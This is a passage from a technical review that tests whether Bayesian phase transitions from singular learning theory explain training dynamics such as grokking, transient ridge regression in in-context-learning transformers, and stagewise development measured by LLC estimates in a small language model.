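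The theory for modular addition makes no such prediction about sample size, because the training set contains all p² pairs, leaving none for testing. For p = 401, the theory predicts that the mixed phase starts at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Rubin and colleagues calculated these values but did not train networks to check them. They also approximate sums over the data with integrals, which they note removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory therefore describes when a posterior starts to learn useful features, but does not explain the delay within a single run.

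Other evidence points to a threshold in the amount of data. Varma and colleagues (2023) found that a network that had generalized could stop generalizing after further training on a smaller dataset, which they called ungrokking. This fits the argument that memorizing is more efficient when there are few examples. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks across values of p, treating p as the size of a physical system. It found a shared boundary and strong evidence against a smooth crossover, but could not determine whether the transition is first-order. None of these studies samples the posterior of a modular-arithmetic network at a series of sample sizes, so it is unknown whether the threshold in training matches a Bayesian one.

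### How much volume each solution has

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on half of the pairs for p = 67, then used a sampling method to estimate how much of the volume of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. On the two tasks that networks grok, x + y and x² + y, networks that generalize occupied most of the volume at low training loss. On x³ + xy² + y, which networks never grok, the networks occupying the largest volume didn't generalize.

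This is the most direct evidence that a posterior would put more weight on the generalizing solution while the network in training is still at the memorizing one. Zhang and colleagues also found no dip in volume between the two solutions, and conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition. They compare it to glass, a liquid that cools too fast to reach equilibrium and then relaxes slowly. They acknowledge that their disagreement with Rubin and colleagues probably comes from the different networks and data. An analysis based on two summary numbers can also miss a barrier, since networks with 10% and 20% test accuracy might fill large volumes that no easy path connects.

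Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, instead measured how the weights moved. On x² + y, the distance the weights traveled in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. When copies of a network branched off with tiny added noise, those that branched later in training stayed similar for longer. Randomly swapping 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path became nearly straight substantially shortened the delay before generalization, as did adding large random noise. A slow or narrow way out would explain these results as well as a barrier would.

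### Explanations that need no posterior

Weight decay is the best-supported rival explanation for grokking. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that gradient flow with weak decay has two phases. Training first moves quickly to a set of critical points, then drifts along that set towards smaller weights over a time inversely proportional to the decay strength. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves linear models exactly and finds that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the decay strength, with no barrier or noise involved. The delay in modular addition followed the same scaling.

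*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of decay strengths for p = 97, with 10 runs at each.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

As weight decay rises tenfold from 0.1 to 1.0, the time falls about sixfold, somewhat less than the tenfold drop expected if the two were inversely proportional. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs and found an even weaker dependence, with exponents of −0.64 for weight decay and −0.50 for the learning rate. The amount of training data had a steeper effect than either.

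**Initialization scale** matters because a run that starts with large weights has further to shrink. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in 2022 that networks generalize only when their weight norm, the overall size of their weights, is in a middle range. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues largely eliminated grokking by fixing the norm at 30. But Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at different values throughout training and found that networks grokked at every value, so no particular norm is necessary. The delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. They also cite reports of networks that grok without weight decay while their norm increases.

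**Lazy-to-rich training** is an explanation of grokking that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023. They argued that the network at first behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which can fit the training data but not the rule, and learns useful features only later. They found generalizing solutions with larger norms than the memorizing ones, which counts against weight norm as the whole explanation. But delayed generalization also occurs in models whose features never change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the delay can depend on learning rate and weight decay in the same way in both kinds of model, so timing alone can't distinguish them.

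**Limited numerical precision** can also stall training. Prieto and colleagues, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), argue that after memorizing, a network without regularization keeps lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the score for the right answer exceeds the others by about 17, the computed loss rounds to zero and the gradient vanishes. Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without weight decay by replacing the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding.

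### Telling trapping from the rivals

Some of these explanations are compatible with a Bayesian one. Weight decay has the same effect on the training objective as a Gaussian prior, so a run that drifts towards smaller weights at equal training loss is moving towards higher posterior density. The weight-decay explanation leaves out volume, which λ measures.

Varying the noise in training shows whether a barrier or slow drift delays grokking. If the network needs noise to cross a barrier, the log of the delay should grow with batch size divided by learning rate, and a run without noise should never grok. Truong and colleagues saw grokking in full-batch training, which has no batch noise, so such a barrier doesn't explain the delay there. Slow drift still counts as kinetic trapping if the posterior prefers the solution the network reaches.

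One can separate the effects of volume and norm by holding the norm fixed and varying the noise. If training favors solutions with larger volume, added noise should shorten the delay before generalization even though the norm cannot fall. Results from a sampler-like optimizer built by Zhang and colleagues are weak evidence for this. It generalized on modular addition in about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay, while the norm rose to about 175. But the optimizer changed much more than the noise, so this is not a clean test.

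The most informative experiment would sample the posterior at many training-set sizes, using the prior that matches the weight decay, to find the threshold size at which generalizing solutions start to hold most of the posterior mass. It would then start training runs from both memorizing and generalizing networks, above and below this threshold. If volume matters, the threshold should differ from the size at which the two solutions have equal norm, and runs should gain or lose the ability to generalize near the threshold. If runs can get trapped, their outcome near the threshold should depend on the starting point for a long time.

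Repeating the same runs in 64-bit arithmetic tests whether numerical precision explains the delay in generalization, which is the easiest alternative explanation to check. If the delay is unchanged, rounding did not cause it.

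## Transformers trained on in-context linear regression

Transformers that learn to do regression from examples in their input can first learn a method that works on any regression problem, then replace it with one that works only on the problems in their training data. This is the reverse of grokking, in which networks memorize first and generalize later. The second method fits the training data better and seems to be more complex, as is usual after a Bayesian transition.

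### One task, two solutions

In-context learning is the ability to infer a rule from examples in the input without changing the weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the rule is a linear function. Each sequence has a hidden task, a vector t of 8 numbers, and contains 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a random vector, and y equals t·x plus a little noise. The network has to predict every y from its x and the pairs before it. Training uses only M tasks, drawn in advance, so M, the task diversity, controls how much there is to memorize.

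Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone,

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y holds the earlier outputs and σ² is the noise variance. This would be the best possible predictor if every sequence had a new task from a standard normal distribution. The memorizing predictor instead stores the M training tasks. It gives task t_m a weight proportional to

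exp(−Σ (y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the earlier pairs, and predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. For any finite M, this is the best predictor on the training distribution.

The two predictors differ mainly in how many pairs they need to identify the task. Ridge has 8 unknowns, so it needs about eight pairs, while the memorizing predictor, with 16 stored tasks, often needs only one or two. After many pairs, the two agree on a training task. On a new task, the memorizing predictor relies on the stored tasks that fit best, and its predictions are poor.

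Raventós and colleagues found that trained transformers behave like the memorizing predictor when M is small and like ridge when M is large. The second result is puzzling because the memorizing predictor always has the lower training loss.

### The detour through ridge

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) follows this behavior through training. It uses two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained at values of M from 1 to 2¹⁵, plus one network that saw a new task in every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 fresh sequences, using Adam, a relative of SGD that scales the step for each parameter separately. The amount of data therefore grew in proportion to training time, which is the most favorable case for the clock claim.

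Carroll and colleagues told the two solutions apart by measuring the loss on sequences with new tasks, which is low for ridge and high for memorization. At the smallest values of M, the networks went straight to memorization. From M = 16 to M = 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge, then rose as the networks memorized, which they call transient ridge. Networks with M = 182 and M = 256 finished between the two solutions. From M = 362 up, the networks reached ridge and stayed there.

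| M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | State at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | Memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

They also compared whole training runs without assuming in advance that ridge and memorization were the relevant solutions. At each checkpoint, they recorded a network's predictions on 512 sequences from one task that every training set contained, a total of 8,192 numbers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the checkpoints of all the networks together. The first component tracked the loss on the shared task, and the second matched the difference between ridge and memorization. As M increased, the paths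 bent further towards ridge, and at large enough M they ended there.

The two components capture only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk can produce smooth curves with turning points under this analysis. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat the turning points as real only because they coincide with the changes in the loss on new tasks.

### Three regimes from two quantities

Comparing the free energies of the two solutions requires their difference in loss, which favors memorization, and their difference in LLC. Carroll and colleagues expected the loss advantage of memorization to shrink as M grows, because a larger set of tasks better resembles the whole normal distribution. They expected the LLC of memorization to rise, because the network has more tasks to store. These trends give three cases.

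1. When M is small, memorization is both more accurate and simpler than ridge, so the posterior never prefers ridge and training should go straight to memorization.
2. When M is intermediate, memorization is more accurate but more complex. The posterior prefers ridge at small n and memorization at large n, so training should pass through ridge.
3. When M is large, memorization is much more complex and has a smaller advantage in loss. The reversal comes at a very large n, and training should still be at ridge when it stops.

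In the second case, the reversal should also come later as M grows. For example, if memorization has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10, and the constants are equal, the critical sample size is about 9,100. Halving the loss difference and doubling the LLC difference raises it to about 42,600.

The measurements support the first part of this account fairly well. As M grew, the loss difference between the ideal predictors shrank. The LLC estimates for networks that ended up memorizing were below the estimate for ridge at small M, rose with M, and crossed it at about the values of M where the detour first appeared. The antecedent claim passes a real test here, because the estimates imply a Bayesian transition where training showed a dynamical one, and none at the small values of M where training went straight to memorization.

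The LLC estimates then flattened above M = 32, although a network that stored every task should need more parameters for each one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks only partly approximate the memorizing predictor. The SGLD chains for the small-M networks, which supply the LLC of memorization, had also not fully converged. In addition, the sampler used an effective sample size of only 30, so an estimated LLC of λ means that the average loss along the chain was λ/30 above the solution's. An estimate above about 45 would therefore mean that this excess was larger than the difference in loss between the two predictors, which is about 1.4 at M = 128 by the rough calculation below.

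### Do the switch times fit?

The step with the lowest loss on new tasks marks when a network starts to turn away from ridge. As predicted, it came later as M grew, rising from 2,570 steps at M = 16 to 14,700 at M = 128. The measure is less useful above M = 128, because networks with M = 512 also reached their lowest loss on new tasks well before the end of training, although they finished near ridge.

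The measured quantities don't easily explain the size of the increase. Between M = 32 and M = 128 the step rose by a factor of 4.6, but the LLC estimates were flat. A rough calculation made for this report, which counts how many stored tasks remain plausible after each pair, puts the difference between the two predictors' losses at about 1.7 for M = 32 and 1.4 for M = 128. With the LLC fixed, that change would delay the reversal by only about a fifth. Either the true LLC of memorization keeps rising with M, or something other than the free energy determines the timing.

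The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Carroll and colleagues raised it steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps, and every network with M up to 724 reached its lowest loss on new tasks during this period. Increasing M by a factor of 8, from 16 to 128, multiplied the number of steps needed to reach that point by 5.7, which is less than proportional. The sum of the learning rates over those steps grew by a factor of 33, which is much more than proportional. Both measures fit the prediction that the switch comes later as M grows, but a theory of exactly how its timing depends on M can't be tested until one decides how to measure time.

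### Reading n literally

The amounts of data pose a more serious problem for the clock claim. At M = 128, the network turned away from ridge after about 15 million sequences. With a loss difference of 1.4, memorization's better fit had by then lowered its free energy by about 21 million relative to ridge. For the posterior to favor neither solution at that point, the LLC of memorization would have to exceed that of ridge by about 1.3 million (an original calculation, like the others in this passage). The LLC at a minimum can't exceed half the number of parameters, or 1.325 million here, so the ridge solution would have to be almost completely degenerate and the memorizing solution hardly degenerate at all.

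A more plausible LLC difference, say 100, would put the critical sample size at about 430 sequences, less than half a batch. The formula has little meaning for so few sequences and so many parameters, but after millions of training sequences, its leading terms clearly favor memorization. Treating the squared errors as a proper Gaussian likelihood and counting all 16 predictions would make the advantage in fit 64 times larger.

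The networks therefore probably passed through ridge because it was easier to reach, rather than for the reason in the simple free energy account. The posterior on the data used so far would already have preferred memorization. This explanation is compatible with the antecedent claim but not with reading n as the number of sequences seen, even though this experiment avoids repeated passes over the same data.

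### What the free energy account leaves open

In the Bayesian account, the posterior always leaves ridge eventually, because the memorizing predictor has a lower loss at every finite M. The networks with M of 362 or more did not leave it. If n is the number of sequences, too little data is an unlikely explanation. At M = 362, the posterior could still be at ridge after all 153.6 million sequences only if the LLC difference were about eight times the highest possible LLC.

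Carroll and colleagues discuss several possible reasons without choosing one. The network may lack the capacity to store so many tasks. It would then have no better solution than ridge to move to, and the posterior would stay at ridge too. Three smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests capacity may play a role. The network may also lose its ability to change. In an earlier study of similar transformers, weights in several modules collapsed towards zero late in training, and the LLC fell. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the LLC fell at a similar stage, roughly when networks near the threshold would have had to switch. Or training may not follow the posterior.

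The comparison also uses the LLCs of end points. The ridge LLCs come from networks trained on very many tasks, whose weights may differ greatly from those of a network at M = 64 that behaves like ridge for a few thousand steps. To examine the transient state more directly, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked near the step where the network turned away from ridge, as expected for a move to a more complex solution. At larger intermediate values, the spike was weak or absent, perhaps because the general decline in LLC hid it.

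Nobody has sampled the posterior of these transformers at a series of sample sizes. The SGLD chains stay near one solution, so they can't show how the posterior divides its probability between ridge and memorization. A sampler that moved freely between the two would be much harder to build for a network with 2.65 million parameters than it was for the toy model of superposition, which has 18. Chains got trapped even in the toy model.

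### Fitting a clock

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, took another approach to the conversion between training time and sample size. They wrote down a Bayesian model with an adjustable clock and fitted the clock to trained networks. Their learner chooses between just two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one (ridge, in the regression task). After N training steps with M tasks, the log of the odds in favor of memorization is

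γ N^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M).

ΔL is the loss advantage of memorization, and ΔK is its additional complexity, which acts as a prior against it. The effective sample size is γN^(1−α), so when α is above zero, each step adds less evidence than the one before. With α = 0.5, 100 times as many steps give only 10 times as much evidence. The network's predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

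The paper justifies the effective sample size by assuming that a network's loss falls towards its final value as a power law, N^(−α). Summing the excess loss over all N steps and dividing by the loss of a predictor gives a constant times N^(1−α). The sum adds up the loss that remains at each step, though the paper describes it as the loss that training has removed. A network that learned more slowly would have a larger sum and so get more effective samples. The formula is therefore better understood as an empirical fit than as a derivation.

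To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored table of tasks, using four standard programs. They used the smallest result to estimate the length of the shortest program and raised it to a fitted power β before taking the difference. This measure has the advantage of not requiring a trained network, but it does not depend on the network's architecture. Their formula also has no λ log n term, because each predictor has a fixed prior probability.

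That leaves three free parameters, α, β and γ. For each of 72 combinations of architecture and task settings, the researchers fitted them to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs, with M from 4 to 4,096, at many checkpoints. They fitted on 80% of the combinations of N and M and tested on the rest. Besides regression, they studied a classification task and a task of guessing the mix of colors in an urn from the balls drawn so far.

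In linear regression, the model's predictions matched those of the transformers with a mean R² of 0.97. The R² is high partly because ridge and memorization nearly agree late in each sequence, so weighting them wrongly there has little effect on the fit. Stronger evidence is that the fitted posterior probability of memorization correlated at 0.99 with a direct measure of how close each network was to memorization rather than ridge. Fitting the weighting directly at each checkpoint would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of the settings. Removing α made the predicted switch to memorization much too fast, and removing β made the penalty for complexity much too strong.

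The model has some limitations. The analysis excludes the start of training, before either predictor described the network well. In three of the classification settings, it multiplies the code size of the generalizing predictor by 5 to make the model fit. With a constant learning rate, the networks often stopped partway towards memorization, though the model predicts full memorization. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau.

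Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch,

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Because the exponent is above 1, the switch time grows faster than linearly with the ratio of complexity to loss advantage. In the urn task, observed switch times grew faster than linearly with M, as predicted. Runs with the two largest values of M took up to 10 million training steps and departed from the predicted curve.

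This is good evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity can describe the whole sequence with one smooth conversion from training steps to evidence. It is weaker evidence that the posterior over the network's weights makes the same transition. The conversion was fitted to the training runs it was supposed to explain, and the fitted β fell exponentially as network width increased, so the conversion has to be fitted again for each architecture. The clock claim would need a conversion that can be calculated in advance for a new network.

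### Competing circuits

Other researchers explain transience by how fast different circuits form, where a circuit is a set of weights that work together on one computation. In this view, the general method appears first because a network can learn it quickly, and memorization later replaces it because memorization has lower loss. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) developed such a model for classification in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. In their model, the network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorizes labels, and a penalty on the in-context circuit can later cause memorization to replace it.

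Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in K, with different causes. The general solution counts the transitions in the sequence so far, while the memorizing one identifies which training chain produced it. Above the first threshold, the general circuit formed after the same number of steps at every K, and below it, memorizing circuits formed first. Gibson and colleagues therefore attribute this threshold to which circuit forms first. The Bayesian account instead puts the corresponding threshold where memorization becomes more complex than the general solution.

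The second threshold concerns the networks that never leave the general solution. Once the general solution appeared, the time until memorization replaced it grew roughly as (K₂ − K)^(−2), so it became infinite at a finite diversity K₂. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how many chains the network can encode. If the same limit applies to regression, the networks that stay at ridge have no better solution available, and the apparent disagreement with the posterior disappears. Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggest instead that these networks are slow to memorize. Their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks still behaved mostly like ridge after 100,000 steps, but were getting closer to the memorizing predictor.

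Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the two methods can also help each other. Their transformers classified handwritten characters either by in-context learning, which uses the labeled examples in the input, or by a mixed method, which uses memorized labels but chooses only among those in the input. In-context learning appeared first, and the mixed method later replaced it. Putting the second-layer weights from the end of training into checkpoints from after the initial drop in loss hardly changed the checkpoints' behavior, so both methods used the same second layer and the switch happened in the first layer.

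On data that only in-context learning could solve, training from scratch plateaued. When Singh and colleagues fixed the second layer at the weights from a network that had ended up with the mixed method, the rest of the network learned in-context learning quickly. The plateau therefore came from the difficulty of learning several parts at once, which comparing the free energies of finished solutions does not capture. They also reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning using gradient descent on four vectors, two of them shared between the methods, with no noise and no posterior.

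Singh and colleagues' most practical result is that in-context learning persisted when the relevant example in the input was identical to the character the network had to classify. They made the two identical to remove the loss advantage of the mixed method. Without that advantage, the free energy comparison also gives no reason for a switch, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

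### Transience without circuits

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduced the sequence in models with no competing circuits. They applied kernel regression, which combines fixed features without learning new ones, to the same regression task with 5 dimensions, 7 example pairs and 16 training tasks. As the number of training sequences grew, the model first learned the average of the training tasks, then came close to ridge, and finally memorized. When the memorizing predictor is expanded in polynomials of the input, the terms up to degree three give roughly ridge, and the higher terms contain the details of individual tasks. Kernel regression learns the low-degree terms from fewer examples, so it comes close to ridge before it memorizes.

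This result bears on the Bayesian side of the hypothesis. Kernel regression makes the same predictions as the mean of a Gaussian-process posterior, so the horizontal axis of Turnbull and Simon's learning curves is a true sample size. As n grows, a Bayesian learner can therefore pass through ridge before it memorizes. This doesn't require a phase transition in the sense of singular learning theory, because a Gaussian-process posterior has no separate phases. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies the training side in a simplified model, where the test loss under noiseless gradient flow rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

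Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on sets of tasks from which they had removed the higher-order statistics, meaning the features of the set that its mean and covariance don't capture. The networks memorized much later, even though the number of tasks stayed the same. This is hard to explain if the number of stored tasks sets the complexity of memorization, since removing those statistics would hardly change the compressed size of the task table.

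## A small language model and a reinforcement-learning agent

In the regression task, researchers can list the solutions between which a posterior might switch. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on ordinary text, so researchers look for stages by tracking the LLC through training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for a small language model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* did it for an agent that learns by trial and error. Neither study sampled a posterior at a series of sample sizes, so both measured changes during training but not Bayesian phase transitions.

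### The LLC along a training run

The language model has about 3.36 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Each batch held 100 fresh passages of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words), so training used about 5 billion tokens in all.

They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with the SGLD method that Chen and colleagues used on the toy model of superposition. At a checkpoint w*, the chains sample from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2), where ℓ is the loss and γ sets how strongly the chains are pulled towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the chains' average loss and the loss at w*. In a quadratic bowl with d directions, each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average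 loss, so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value.

The usual choice of nβ is n/log n, about 324,000 for the 5 million training passages. Hoogland and colleagues used 21.7, which comes from applying the same formula to the batch size of 100. They explain that colder sampling needs smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains. Although the checkpoints are generally not local minima, the estimates were stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough. The researchers leave the reason as an open problem.

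To find the stages, they smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the log of the training step, and put a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. The idea comes from the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior stays in one phase between transitions. Each boundary therefore marks a plateau, and each stage between two boundaries corresponds to a transition. The result depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the tolerance for "close to zero".

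| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found |

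The descriptions in the last column come from separate measurements. The network's predictions matched the word-pair frequencies in the data most closely at the end of LM1, when they were within 0.3 nats of the best possible score (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). During LM2, the network began to use the positions of tokens, which it needs for longer sequences.

During LM3 and LM4, the model builds a circuit that continues repeated text. Heads in the first layer record which token came before each position. An induction head in the second layer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. For example, the model reads "Dursley" as three fragments, and after the name has appeared once, it predicts the later fragments much better the next time.

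LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed, but LM5 split in two in three of the runs. Hoogland and colleagues note that the vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens may exaggerate the plateau after LM1 because it makes individual word pairs more frequent.

### How the estimate depends on the loss

The rises in the LLC are less informative than they look because the sampling temperature is high. The estimate is 21.7 times the gap between the chains' average loss and the checkpoint's loss. In LM4, the estimate rose by 8.62, so the gap widened by 0.40. The checkpoint's loss fell by the same amount, so the chains' average loss didn't change. In LM2, the gap widened by 1.04 while the checkpoint's loss fell by 1.22, so the chains' average loss fell by only 0.18.

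This is what one would see if chains started at either end of a stage drifted to equally poor weights. The estimates are on the order of 100, which puts the chains' loss 4 to 5 nats above the checkpoint's, about as much as training removed in total. A chain with a loss that high is hardly exploring the neighborhood of one solution. The fall in the estimate during LM3 is more informative because it goes against this tendency, and both the checkpoint's loss and the chains' loss fall.

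### Influence that peaks at transitions

Later work studied the same kinds of model in finer detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the five stages as its timeline and measures susceptibilities, which describe how the posterior near a checkpoint would respond to a small change in the data. Wang and colleagues (2025) used LLCs restricted to parts of a transformer to detect attention heads taking on different roles.

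*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives a new prediction from the Bayesian picture. The influence of training example i on example j is how much the expected loss on j changes when i gets slightly more weight. For a posterior, it equals minus the covariance of the two losses. Suppose that the posterior puts probability p on one phase and 1 − p on another. The covariance then has an average within-phase part and a between-phase part,

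p(1 − p) · D_i · D_j,

where D_i is the difference between the two phases' expected losses on example i. If the differences are 2 nats and 1 nat, this part is 0.5 when the phases are equally probable and 0.02 when one of them has 99%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the phases disagree, and it can change sign.

The paper tests this in a two-layer linear network that learns a hierarchy of objects, first animals versus plants, then mammals versus birds, then dogs versus cats. More weight on "dog" helps the network learn "sparrow" early on, when it is learning to separate animals from plants, and hurts later, when it has to separate mammals from birds. Removing "dog" for 100 epochs harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, as the influence curve predicted.

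In a second test, the mutual influence of tokens in repeated patterns rose sharply as induction heads formed in a 14-million-parameter language model. The researchers then retrained a 3-million-parameter model several times, each time multiplying the weight of these tokens by four for 500 steps. Induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight between steps 4,000 and 5,500 made them form as early as step 5,000, while extra weight near the start delayed them or prevented them from forming stably.

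The retraining is good evidence that the timing of data matters, but weak evidence for a Bayesian transition. The influence estimator keeps its sampling chains near one checkpoint, so the sampled distribution can't easily be split between two phases, and a measured peak may not be the between-phase term. In the linear network, the paper derives the same peaks and sign changes from the exact equations of gradient descent, which contain no posterior. For induction heads, extra examples may be useless until the network has the parts it builds the circuit from.

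### Tokens seen and tokens needed

The language model saw fresh text at every step, which is the best case for treating training time as sample size. The table has everything the leading terms of the free energy formula need. In LM2, the loss falls by 1.22 and the LLC rises by 22.5, so the free energies before and after the stage are equal when

1.22 n = 22.5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 81 (an original calculation, like the others in this passage). Each predicted token adds its own log-likelihood, so n counts tokens. By this formula, the posterior would give up the word-pair solution after 81 tokens, less than a tenth of one passage. Training entered LM2 after 92 million tokens and left it after 666 million. Counting whole passages is more generous, but the run had still seen 90,000 of them when LM2 began, over 1,000 times the critical size.

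Errors in the LLC can't explain the gap. Even if the LLC rose during LM2 by its highest possible value, about 1.68 million, the critical sample size would be about 23 million tokens, which training reached by step 230. For the constant terms to explain the gap instead, they would have to favor the word-pair solution by more than 100 million, and nothing suggests a difference that large.

Equating training time with sample size is therefore wrong by a factor of about a million. If SGD instead acts like a posterior at a high temperature, with each token counting for a millionth of an example, that fraction would have to change from stage to stage. The same calculation gives critical sizes of 43 for LM1, 99 for LM4 and 14 for LM5. Between the start of LM2 and the start of LM4, the number of tokens seen grew more than ninefold, while the critical size grew by 22%. LM5 comes after LM4 but has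 a smaller critical size, so the effective sample size would have to shrink during training, though the late LLC estimates are noisy.

The simpler reading is that the network was far behind the posterior throughout training and learned word pairs first because they were easy to reach. The same reading applies to the regression transformers that passed through ridge regression.

### Does the formula apply to networks this large?

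A critical size of 81 is not a believable prediction for a network with over 3 million parameters. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula may fail for such networks at any realistic n, because the neglected terms could stay large until n is exponentially large in some power of the number of parameters. The theory also assumes that the loss is exactly degenerate. If a network only approximates the idealized solution, for example by building a polynomial out of sigmoids, the loss is only approximately degenerate. In the strict limit, the formula then gives the same answer as for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, apart from small corrections for the network's symmetries.

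Vaintrob's clearest example is the factorization of a matrix into two smaller ones, as in a linear network. In matrices taken from trained networks, most singular values follow a power law: the i-th is roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The free energy formula requires a clear gap between the modes that count as zero and those that don't, which a power law lacks. With α = 0.4 and unit noise, about 316 modes exceed the detection limit 1/√n at n = 100, and about 750 at n = 200. Because the effective rank keeps growing with n, no single λ describes the free energy over any useful range of n. Vaintrob reports that even the formula's leading growth term is wrong here. The second example is a theory of modular addition in which the leading term comes from the spread of weights across many hidden units, not from any one singularity.

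The usual reply is that only experiments can settle this, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* says the same about the terms it neglects. The best evidence for the formula comes from the toy model of superposition, but a network with 18 parameters is too small to test an objection about high dimension. Murfet wrote in an online discussion that no one had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, though one could be reasonably confident that they exist.

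A better reply is that much of the empirical work doesn't need the limit. An LLC estimate at finite temperature measures how quickly the loss rises around a checkpoint at that scale, whether or not there is an exact singularity there. Vaintrob largely agrees and praises this work, but would prefer to call the measured quantities by their physics names, such as heat capacity. On this reply, however, the formula can no longer be used to predict critical sample sizes. An LLC measured at nβ = 21.7 describes the landscape for a learner with about 22 examples, and the value may not be the same at n = 92 million.

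### An agent in a grid

In the reinforcement-learning study, regret replaces the loss. Regret is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). A mouse moves through an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. If it arrives at step T, it receives γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers chooses the moves and learns by REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

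A posterior needs a likelihood, and rewards don't supply one. The study borrows a principle from control theory that sets probability proportional to exp(−cost). Its data are n episodes τ_i, each with a cost g(τ_i) equal to the best possible return from that starting position minus the return the agent got. Because an older policy w_i generated each episode, the study reweights its cost by how likely the candidate policy w was to act the same way:

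G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] · g(τ_i),

where q_w(τ) is the probability of episode τ under policy w. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio. The posterior over policies is then proportional to exp(−n G_n(w)) φ(w).

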